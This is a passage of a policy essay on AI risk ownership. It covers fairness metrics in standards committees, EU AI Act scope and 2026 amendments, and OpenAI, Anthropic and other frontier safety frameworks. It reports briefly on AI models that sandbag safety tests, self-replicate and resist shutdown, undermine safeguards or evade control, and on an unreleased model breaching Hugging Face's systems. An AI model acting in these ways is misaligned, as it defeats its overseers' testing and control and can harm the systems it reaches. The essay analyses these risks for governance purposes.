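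Engineers can use a Class III model by putting conventional protection around it. Suppose a neural network controls the heating of a chemical reactor, and a simple relay cuts the power at 180°C. If the relay can prevent an explosion on its own, engineers can certify the relay and need not prove much about the network.

The arrangement works only if a sensor can measure the quantity and everyone accepts the limit. It would not help the retailer's applicants, because there is no agreed way to measure unfairness and no agreed level at which to cut the power.

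### The case for keeping committees out of questions of value

Goodman bases this argument on who sits on the committees. European standards bodies are private organisations whose members largely represent industry, and the public cannot vote them out. The Commission's guidance therefore says that legislators must make the political choices, including setting the maximum exposure to a hazard. Legislators have done this for toys.

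Goodman found that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not follow this division of labour. The proposal required the remaining risk to be "judged acceptable" but did not explain how to judge it. Weighing one fundamental right against another is normally a task for legislatures and constitutional courts. Goodman doubted that standards bodies would provide precise answers, and thought providers would end up making the decisions themselves.

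Many of the experts interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi were similarly sceptical. Members of a standards committee have to present their disagreements as technical. One interviewee said that committees are used to deciding on proper procedures but have no tradition of resolving ethical disputes.

International committees also work across different legal systems. In the United States, the four-fifths rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as a possible sign of discrimination. Another interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to deploy a standard based on that rule. Other experts were more hopeful and thought standards could offer more general technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position.

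These doubts are partly why Roberts and Ziosi would limit standards bodies to well-established problems, mainly through management and process standards. On this view, a committee can require the retailer to test its model for bias, record the results and name someone to act on them. Technical specialists elsewhere would supply the detailed tests.

### The objection that metrics and thresholds already contain values

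This division is difficult to apply because a test has to measure something specific. Suppose the retailer compares two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 50 could do the job well, but in group B only 20 could, perhaps because few had access to the right training. The model shortlists 80% of the capable applicants in each group, 40 from A and 16 from B.

One measure of fairness, predictive parity, requires the same proportion of shortlisted applicants to be suitable in both groups. Suppose the model shortlists 50 people from A and 20 from B, and 80% of those shortlisted in each group can do the job. Then ten of the people shortlisted from A and four of those from B are unsuitable. A has 50 unsuitable applicants in total and B has 80, so an unsuitable applicant has a 20% chance of being shortlisted in A and a 5% chance in B.

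Another measure requires equal false positive rates, so that unsuitable applicants have the same chance of being shortlisted in both groups. To raise that chance to 20% in B, the model would have to shortlist 16 unsuitable people from B alongside the 16 capable ones. Half of B's shortlist would then be unsuitable, compared with a fifth of A's, and recruiters might come to distrust every candidate from B.

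The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. If *p* is the share of capable applicants in a group, *t* the share of those whom the model shortlists, and *v* the share of the shortlist that is capable, the false positive rate is

*t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *p* differs between the groups and the model makes mistakes, equal values of *t* and *v* produce unequal false positive rates. Goodman uses a similar conflict in COVID-19 diagnosis to show that both measures are reasonable but a developer often cannot satisfy them together. A committee that recommends either measure is judging which kind of unfairness is worse.

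Thresholds raise the same problem, because no measurement can determine which one is right. In the original example, the retailer shortlisted women at 70% of the rate for men, so it would fail the four-fifths rule. If it shortlisted 240 women, it would just pass, although 60 fewer women than men would still reach the next stage. A committee that adopted a 95% threshold instead would reduce the permitted gap to 15.

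Auditors already set such thresholds. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes how the audit firm Eticas grades leaks of personal data. A model that reveals data a user has just entered gets the worst severity score if the leak rate is 60% or higher. For training data, the threshold is 30%, because the people concerned had no idea they were exposed. The reasoning is sensible, and the paper acknowledges that the thresholds "encode a judgment", but the firm published them only as a worked example and keeps most of its other thresholds private.

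The objection is convincing but limited. A committee that refuses to choose a metric leaves the choice to providers and auditors, who have paying customers and less obligation to explain themselves. The plan to let faster institutions write the detailed tests has the same weakness. MLCommons, one of the bodies Roberts and Ziosi mention, is an engineering consortium that writes benchmarks. It may well write better tests than ISO, but it has no stronger claim to decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

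Committees are not necessarily the right bodies to settle the question, because a metric they choose can still favour the people with the most time to attend. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid industry experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five. The European Ombudsman called on the Commission in November to make the process more open, after a complaint about transparency and the mix of experts in JTC 21 (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

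The draft of EN 18286 offers a partial remedy in an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. The retailer could ask women's groups and its own staff which errors they consider worst before choosing a metric. But the annex is only informative, and the retailer would still make the final decision.

Goodman instead proposes regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies test AI systems together with a regulator. Decisions made in these trials could gradually build up into shared conventions on questions such as which metric suits hiring, and a public authority would then take part in the choice. According to Dhiman, the EU has postponed the deadline for national sandboxes to 2 August 2027. The high-risk rules will apply to hiring models from 2 December that year, so conventions would have only four months to develop in a sandbox that opens on the deadline.

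## Boundaries by use and legal category: the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its boundaries largely by what people use AI for and which legal category a product belongs to. The retailer's hiring model faces the Act's strictest requirements because the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use. If the retailer used the same software to sort photographs of its stock, hardly any duties would apply.

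An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. The second is to be a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment. Chatbots and some other systems are subject to transparency requirements, and most of the rest are subject to no requirements. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* says 85% of AI systems fall in this last group, an estimate from the time of the original proposal.

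The Act can therefore leave a risk without an owner even though it does not exclude that risk. The boiler manufacturer's support assistant is in scope, but it is not part of the boiler. Annex III covers systems that sort emergency calls, but a complaints inbox probably does not count as an emergency line. The manufacturer has to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, but does not have to check whether the assistant closes carbon monoxide reports unread.

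### What Article 2 excludes

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, contains the current wording of Article 2, which sets the Act's scope.

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company. *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the reasons. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and defence policy is subject to public international law, which the drafters considered a better framework for AI in war.

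The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The European Student Think Tank's *Blind Spots in AI Governance* (2025) quotes the preamble, under which a military system comes into scope if someone uses it, even temporarily, for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes. An army that lends its image-analysis software to the police therefore brings that use under the Act.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) points out that national security can be hard to distinguish from ordinary public security. It also argues that the Act's exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020, the Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when governments ordered private telecoms companies to hand over data for national security. The AI Act, by contrast, excludes national security activities regardless of who carries them out.

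Other laws cover part of the gap. Data protection law applies to most systems that process personal data about people in the EU. It has an exclusion for national security, which Verfassungsblog describes as limited. But data protection law mainly governs how organisations use personal data, so it is a poor substitute for a safety test.

Two more exclusions protect research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it reaches the market or enters service. The preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives freedom of science and support for innovation as the reasons. Product rules would also be difficult to apply to a system that changes often and has no users.

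*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers not to rely too heavily on these exclusions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that laboratory work often overlaps with real-world testing, and scientific work with commercial work. For example, a university that develops a scan reader with a device company's money may be doing both scientific and commercial work.

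Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, which matters for test cars like the one in Tempe. Under Article 60a, which the omnibus added, a member state may allow real-world testing of AI in cars and aircraft if it adopts a framework that requires the developer to agree a testing plan with an authority. That authority would meet all three conditions of the ownership test, because it would be responsible for the testing, could stop it and would receive evidence about it. But no member state has to adopt such a framework.

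### Aviation and the hand-off in Article 108

Annex I has two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the AI Act applies alongside the product's own law. Section B includes cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in these products from nearly the whole Act, including the requirements on risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. The EU intends to impose these requirements through each product's own law.

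The main argument for this is that EASA already examines aircraft and knows how they fail. A second authority examining the same flight computer could give the manufacturer conflicting instructions. The European Union wanted to bring AI requirements into aviation without interfering with the existing authorities and approval procedures.

Article 108 does this by adding a sentence to several articles of the EU's main aviation law. When the Commission uses one of those articles to adopt detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". The added sentence is addressed to the Commission, so manufacturers and airlines have no new duties until the Commission adopts such rules. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for those rules.

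This hand-off is rather loose. It has no deadline, and the preamble to the omnibus states only that the laws in Section B will incorporate the requirements "in due course". The Commission must consider the requirements but does not have to reproduce them.

The original Article 108 missed some relevant parts of aviation law. The omnibus added the same sentence to seven more articles, a change the European Union called a technical correction. The correction came in time because the hand-off took effect only in July 2026, but the omission shows how easily a list of cross-references can leave something out.

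Some aviation software may fall outside the AI requirements of both laws. The airline's model for scheduling corrosion inspections is probably not a safety component of an aircraft, and Annex III does not list aircraft maintenance. EASA still oversees maintenance organisations, but the AI Act gives it no particular reason to ask about the model.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements by at least a year. The European Union said that standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

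| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Obligations for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Hand-offs to the laws in Section B | 27 July 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
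| High-risk requirements for the products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

In December 2026, the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the obligations for general-purpose models apply, but the high-risk requirements do not. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The high-risk requirements will also not cover every system in use after those dates. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one unit sold by then exempts all later units of the same type and model. A private clinic could therefore buy an AI system for reading medical scans in 2030 that has never had to meet the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Frequent updates may end the exemption sooner for many products,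 but the exemption gives companies a reason to describe each update as minor.

The omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. This hand-off is much firmer than aviation's. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

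Even this hand-off leaves a gap for the warehouse robots. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will provide. Such an agreement would be close to the list of interface responsibilities that the warehouse lacked. But Article 25 is not among the provisions that the new machinery requirements must reflect. The model company will still have to give the robot maker general documentation, under a separate duty for general-purpose models, but it may not have to help test the planner on the warehouse floor.

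The route planner might not count as high-risk anyway, because its purpose is efficiency rather than safety. The amended definition of a safety component also covers systems that would endanger people if they failed or malfunctioned, but the planner's supplier could argue that nothing had failed.

Medical devices nearly moved as well. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements for devices into device law, but the Council, which represents national governments, prevailed and kept both sets of rules. A separate proposal from December 2025 to simplify device law has reopened the question. The European Parliament (2025) describes this proposal as a way to reduce the burden on manufacturers. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the proposal would move devices to Section B, where the high-risk requirements would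 no longer apply unless the Commission added them through later acts.

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed this move when Parliament considered it for the omnibus. It argued that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose its meaningful obligations. That criticism seems fair if the later acts have no deadline, but weaker if device law gets a hand-off like the one for machinery. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on the proposal in December.

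### Models, systems and agents

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems that contain them. A model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The model's provider must document it. If the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, or the Commission designates it, the provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice describes how to meet these obligations. The high-risk requirements apply to the provider of a system and depend on the system's intended purpose.

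The division makes sense for a scan reader. The model company knows how it trained the model but not what every customer will do with it, while the device manufacturer knows the hospital but did not see the training. The division is harder to make for an agent, because its behaviour depends on both the model and the tools and instructions someone else gives it.

The Act does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the rules for models and systems are sufficient to cover agents, but calls its views "only preliminary". The omnibus added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, under emerging technologies that no other code covers.

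Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on where it operates, what it does and whose rights it affects, and very little on its architecture. Most agents consist of a language model that calls tools, but one that answers customers' questions is mainly subject to transparency requirements under the Act, while one that ranks job applicants is high-risk. A company can turn the first kind of agent into the second by giving it access to CVs.

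Suppose a software company sells an office agent that books travel and answers email, and a customer's manager asks it to rank staff for promotion, which is a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat the agent as high-risk from the start if the company had advertised it for almost any task without consistently excluding high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising contradicted it.

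If the software company did exclude promotion decisions everywhere, its customer may become the provider by changing the agent's intended purpose. The customer would then need technical documentation for an agent it did not build. The original provider must normally help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. That disclaimer can leave the duties with the customer, which is less able to carry them out.

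The agent might also produce the ranking without being asked. If the manager tells it to fill a team leader's post, it might decide to score the staff from their emails. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its documents and advertising. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A use that the agent chooses fits neither definition well, although a regulator could argue that the manager's vague instruction was foreseeable.

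A high-risk system that changes after sale may also need a new assessment if the change is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. But an agent that stores memories and adjusts its plans may change gradually without anyone releasing an update. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. They recommend that providers begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is good advice, but an inventory is hard to complete for an agent that can write and run its own code.

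The draft guidelines address attempts to avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk task among several agents that each look harmless. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission would assess such linked systems as a whole. The guidelines are not binding. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

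The omnibus simplifies supervision of agents built by the same company or group as their model, because the Commission's AI Office generally supervises both. The Office can demand access and explanations, inspect premises, order changes and impose fines, so it could be a risk owner in the full sense for any risk the Act covers. If another company builds the agent, a national authority usually supervises the agent and the Commission supervises the model. Other authorities still supervise AI in the products listed in Annex I, even when one company builds everything.

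### One model in five settings

Five organisations use a hypothetical general-purpose model that analyses images. In training, the model scored better when it gave quick, confident answers, so it learned to pass over images that were hard to make out. In each case, the Commission can demand documents about the model from the company that made it, but the Commission is not responsible for the safety of what others build with the model.

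A device manufacturer uses the model in software that decides which brain scans a hospital radiologist should read first. A patient moves during the scan, the image blurs, and the model puts a scan showing a bleed at the bottom of the list. Device law generally requires such software to have a certificate from an independent assessment body. The national device authority is responsible for devices on its market and can order their withdrawal or demand the manufacturer's records. The authority therefore meets all three conditions without the AI Act. From August 2028, the Act would also require evidence about training data, logging and human oversight, unless devices move to Section B first.

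**A car.** A carmaker uses the model to recognise objects ahead, and the model ignores an unclear shape that is a person lying in the road. In the EU, unlike in the United States, a national authority must approve each type of car before it is sold. The authority can demand tests and refuse or withdraw approval, so the risk has an owner. The AI Act's requirements will apply to the car only when the Commission writes them into vehicle rules.

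The EU AI Act may cover the roadside camera that missed a cyclist better than it covers the car. Annex III includes safety components in the management of road traffic, so the camera's model could be classed as high-risk from December 2027. The Act would then cover a risk that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. This depends on whether the supplier intended the camera to protect cyclists or only to count traffic.

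An avionics company wants to use the model to warn pilots about objects on the runway. EASA meets all three conditions, as it does for any new aircraft design, and it would probably refuse approval under its present limits on AI. EASA therefore owns the risk whether or not the Commission completes the hand-off in Article 108.

Analysts at a defence ministry use the model to pick out drone images that show civilians near a target, but it discards images in which people are only blurred shapes. The AI Act does not apply to this use. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to take precautions to protect civilians, but it does not give an outside inspector the right to see test results before the ministry uses the model.

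The ministry can still own the risk if it makes someone responsible, lets that person stop the system and demands tests from the contractor. That person would work inside an organisation that wants the system in service. Some parliaments and national auditors can ask questions, though often without access to secret material. If the ministry later passed the software to border police, the Act could apply to the new use, and the police would have to make sure the software complied.

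A university research laboratory adapts the model to sort microscope images. The research exclusion applies, and the likely harm is a few wasted months or a mistaken paper. The laboratory then connects the system to cameras so that it can monitor chemical experiments overnight and alert a technician to danger. The model fails to detect thin smoke because the image is unclear.

The university might claim that this, too, is solely for scientific research, but as an employer it must protect the technician under workplace safety law, whatever the AI Act excludes. As in the warehouse, a labour inspector could own the risk by asking how the monitoring system performs. If the university instead tested a scan reader on live patients, the rules on clinical studies of medical devices would apply, and an ethics committee would have to review the study.

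Each authority would see only its own part of the problem. The device authority might learn of a missed bleed and the vehicle authority of a missed pedestrian, and each could reasonably blame the product it regulates. If the model counts as having systemic risk, its provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which could then notice the pattern. But the provider would have to learn of the incidents from its customers, and the defence ministry is unlikely to tell it.

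## Boundaries by severity and measurability: frontier company frameworks

In these five examples, only the company that made the image model could have tested it before the others began using it. Such a company's frontier safety framework largely determines which dangers it looks for. The framework probably wouldn't cover a tendency to skip blurred images, because these frameworks cover only a few risks that companies consider severe enough to plan for and, in most cases, measurable enough to test.

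### OpenAI's five criteria

Few companies publish a rule for choosing which risks to track closely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one, which draws partly on Meta's. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of AI to speed up AI research). OpenAI was still applying this April 2025 version in September 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

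A risk is plausible if someone can trace a causal pathway from the AI capability to severe harm. Biological weapons meet this test because specialists can describe each stage of making one and where a model might help. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. It has not met the test so far because OpenAI considers the existing accounts of how it would lead to disaster too immature.

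OpenAI considers a risk measurable if it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. In cybersecurity, for example, a tester can check whether the model can break into a well-defended network. Nuclear weapons risk fails this criterion, and OpenAI stopped tracking it in 2025, partly because much of the expertise is classified and nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. Some government laboratories could presumably measure the risk, so "unmeasurable" here means unmeasurable by OpenAI.

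OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An engineered epidemic would qualify. Harm from the boiler manufacturer's assistant would not, even if the assistant closed carbon monoxide reports unread for years, and neither would a disaster that killed hundreds, as the two 737 MAX crashes did. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safety measures for lesser harms.

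A risk is net new if the same kind of perpetrator could not have caused the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. A novice making a known biological weapon counts as net new even if a state laboratory could already make it, whereas a propaganda office paying writers to run fake accounts does not. But including cost makes the criterion open to broad interpretation. If a model does the writers' work for a hundredth of their wages, the same campaign arguably becomes net new.

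The fixed date at least avoids the rising baselines that Ziosi and colleagues warned about, but another part of OpenAI's framework allows for a moving baseline. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must then announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase.

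The last criterion requires that the harm be immediate or have no feasible remedy. An attack on a power grid takes effect immediately. OpenAI believes self-improvement could be irremediable if capabilities grew too fast for anyone to track. A gradual loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI for diagnosis would not meet the criterion, because it is slow and hospitals could retrain them. It is less certain that they would, since slow harms rarely seem urgent.

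A risk must meet all five criteria to be tracked, so one that could kill millions can stay off the list because nobody has a good test for it.

### What tracking commits OpenAI to

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for tracked risks. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical", the model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

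OpenAI places five "Research Categories" below its tracked risks: nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomous replication, long-range autonomy (carrying out a long harmful plan without human direction), sandbagging (performing differently on safety tests than in real use), and undermining safeguards. It commits to studying how each could cause harm, developing better tests, and publishing summaries where feasible. These are open-ended deferrals because OpenAI has set no date by which this work must lead to a decision.

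Some research categories can still lead to action, but mostly in combination with a tracked risk. If a model can carry out long plans by itself, for example, OpenAI calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment only if the model has also reached High or Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement.

The Critical threshold had its first real test in 2026, when OpenAI determined on 7 August that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to both events. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and isolated Astra more strictly. It also expanded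 its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

Some Astra training continued under the new controls, so it is debatable whether this was the halt the framework calls for. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then. The Hugging Face breach also explains some of the measures. Even so, OpenAI accepted delays and expense because a measurable capability had reached a published threshold, and no research category has a comparable threshold.

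### Persuasion leaves the framework and returns

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed persuasion among the risks it evaluated, along with cybersecurity, weapons, autonomy and "unknown unknowns". Two months later, it dropped persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the old rules, OpenAI would not release any model above medium, so persuasion was one level from blocking a release when OpenAI stopped tracking it.

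OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed. Severity seems the most likely, since a manipulated election would seldom kill thousands of people directly, though the economic damage might be very large. Measurement is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, because the company had been grading its models on persuasion until then.

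OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, setting rules for how its models should behave, and investigating influence operations. Anthropic also relies mainly on rules for customers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathered the rules on deceptive campaigns into one section, after state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude models to run fake accounts and news sites. Such rules let a company act against a user it catches, but they do not make anyone responsible for deciding whether a model is too persuasive to release.

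Fortune reported that several experts praised the 2025 revision's clearer categories and attention to newer threats, while others were worried. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

OpenAI returned to persuasion because of legal requirements. In May 2026, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices meet the new rules in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because the area is so new.

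That statement is odd, because OpenAI had already rated this risk in its own models. Its other argument, that monitoring after release is more useful than testing beforehand, is better, since an influence operation depends on accounts, messages and audiences that do not exist in a laboratory. But this argument supports using a different kind of evidence, and the company could still commit to restricting a model if misuse reached a set level.

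### Anthropic's thresholds and its pause commitment

Anthropic puts no figure on severity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, concerns "catastrophic" risks such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It has four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons
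- AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where it could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in sensitive fields

Anthropic's policy sets no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracks. It sets none for nuclear weapons either, although the company added a threshold for CBRN weapons in March 2025, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic leaves other kinds of harm to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and covers legal duties that go beyond the policy in separate documents. The policy does not explain every omission, but it requires Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, to state the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess.

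Anthropic acknowledges that measurability affects its threshold for automated research. It lists energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where very fast progress could be dangerous, but for now it evaluates only AI research, partly because AI research is easier to assess. The company's other reason is that faster AI research could, it argues, quickly bring on all the other threats.

One way to meet this threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). One way to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is for a new generation of model to take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress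 took in 2024, for several months running. The two companies could therefore observe the same acceleration and reach different conclusions.

Before February 2026, Anthropic had also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The rewritten policy separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

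Anthropic presents this as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledges that this has not yet happened. It has retained some commitments that apply when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

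thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. The collective action argument is strongest against a long pause by one company. It is a weaker reason to drop a promise of a short pause, because a leading developer would lose little ground.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company did this without having promised to. But when a pause is voluntary, outsiders cannot point to an agreed condition for ending it.

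### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, uses 65 weighted criteria to compare twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the company does not mention the matter, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, while Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. A company that matched the group's best provision on every criterion would score 54%.

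Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas on the study's list: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research. It also has an entry for instrumental reasoning, the kind of planning a model might use to get around human control. OpenAI said harmful manipulation did not meet its criteria, but the risk evidently met Google DeepMind's.

Meta uses criteria like OpenAI's, but it starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in to a corporate network protected by best security practices, and works back to what could cause them. Meta scored highest for this kind of risk modelling, with 41%. Like those of every company except Google DeepMind, Meta's framework omitted at least one of the four areas. Stelling and colleagues found that neither Meta nor OpenAI explained why the risks it left out failed its criteria.

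One of the 65 criteria asks whether a company documents its reasons for excluding risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, scored above 10%, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The other nine companies scored 10% or less:

- Amazon
- Cohere
- Google DeepMind
- Magic
- Meta
- Microsoft
- Naver
- NVIDIA
- xAI

Cohere at least explained why it excluded radiological and nuclear risks, autonomy, and self-replication. It found the studies of their likelihood methodologically immature and often unclear about how harm would occur. That criticism may be fair, but weak studies don't show that the risks are small.

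The companies did even worse at looking for risks that have not yet been identified, with all twelve scoring between 0% and 10%. NVIDIA mentioned possible tests for "emerging risks", and Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might reveal some. No company committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk, although OpenAI's earlier framework had included a category for them.

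These scores cover only what companies put in writing, and practice can be better or worse. For example, xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The study checked whether commitments exist, not how well they work. Its benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience, so low marks were likely. Anthropic's score also predates the February 2026 rewrite. The near-zero scores on unknown risks are harder to excuse, though, because a company can promise to look for new dangers before it knows how to measure them.

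The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, covers eight kinds of risk. Four roughly match the areas on SaferAI's list. The other four are crime using AI-generated content, unreliable performance, effects on jobs, and threats to human autonomy, none of which companies typically monitor under their frameworks.

The *International AI Safety Report* has narrowed its own scope, too. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but the report now concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and careful analysis may be most useful. It names a United Nations scientific panel among the bodies considering the broader concerns. Leaving research on those concerns to a scientific panel is reasonable, but the panel cannot own the risks because it cannot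 order a company to change a model.

### What California and the EU require

Two sets of legal rules now limit companies' discretion over their frameworks. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to submit one to the AI Office.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

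The financial threshold is less than a hundredth of OpenAI's. But the single-incident rule excludes harms that are large only in total. If a model helps a thousand fraudsters steal $2 million each, the losses reach $2 billion without any one incident coming near the threshold. An influence campaign is even less likely to qualify, because neither votes nor public trust counts as property.

The EU's code sets no such figure. It requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a structured process to look for others, including risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

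| Document | How severe the harm must be | Main risks named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic, with no figure | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion, in one incident | CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, evading control |
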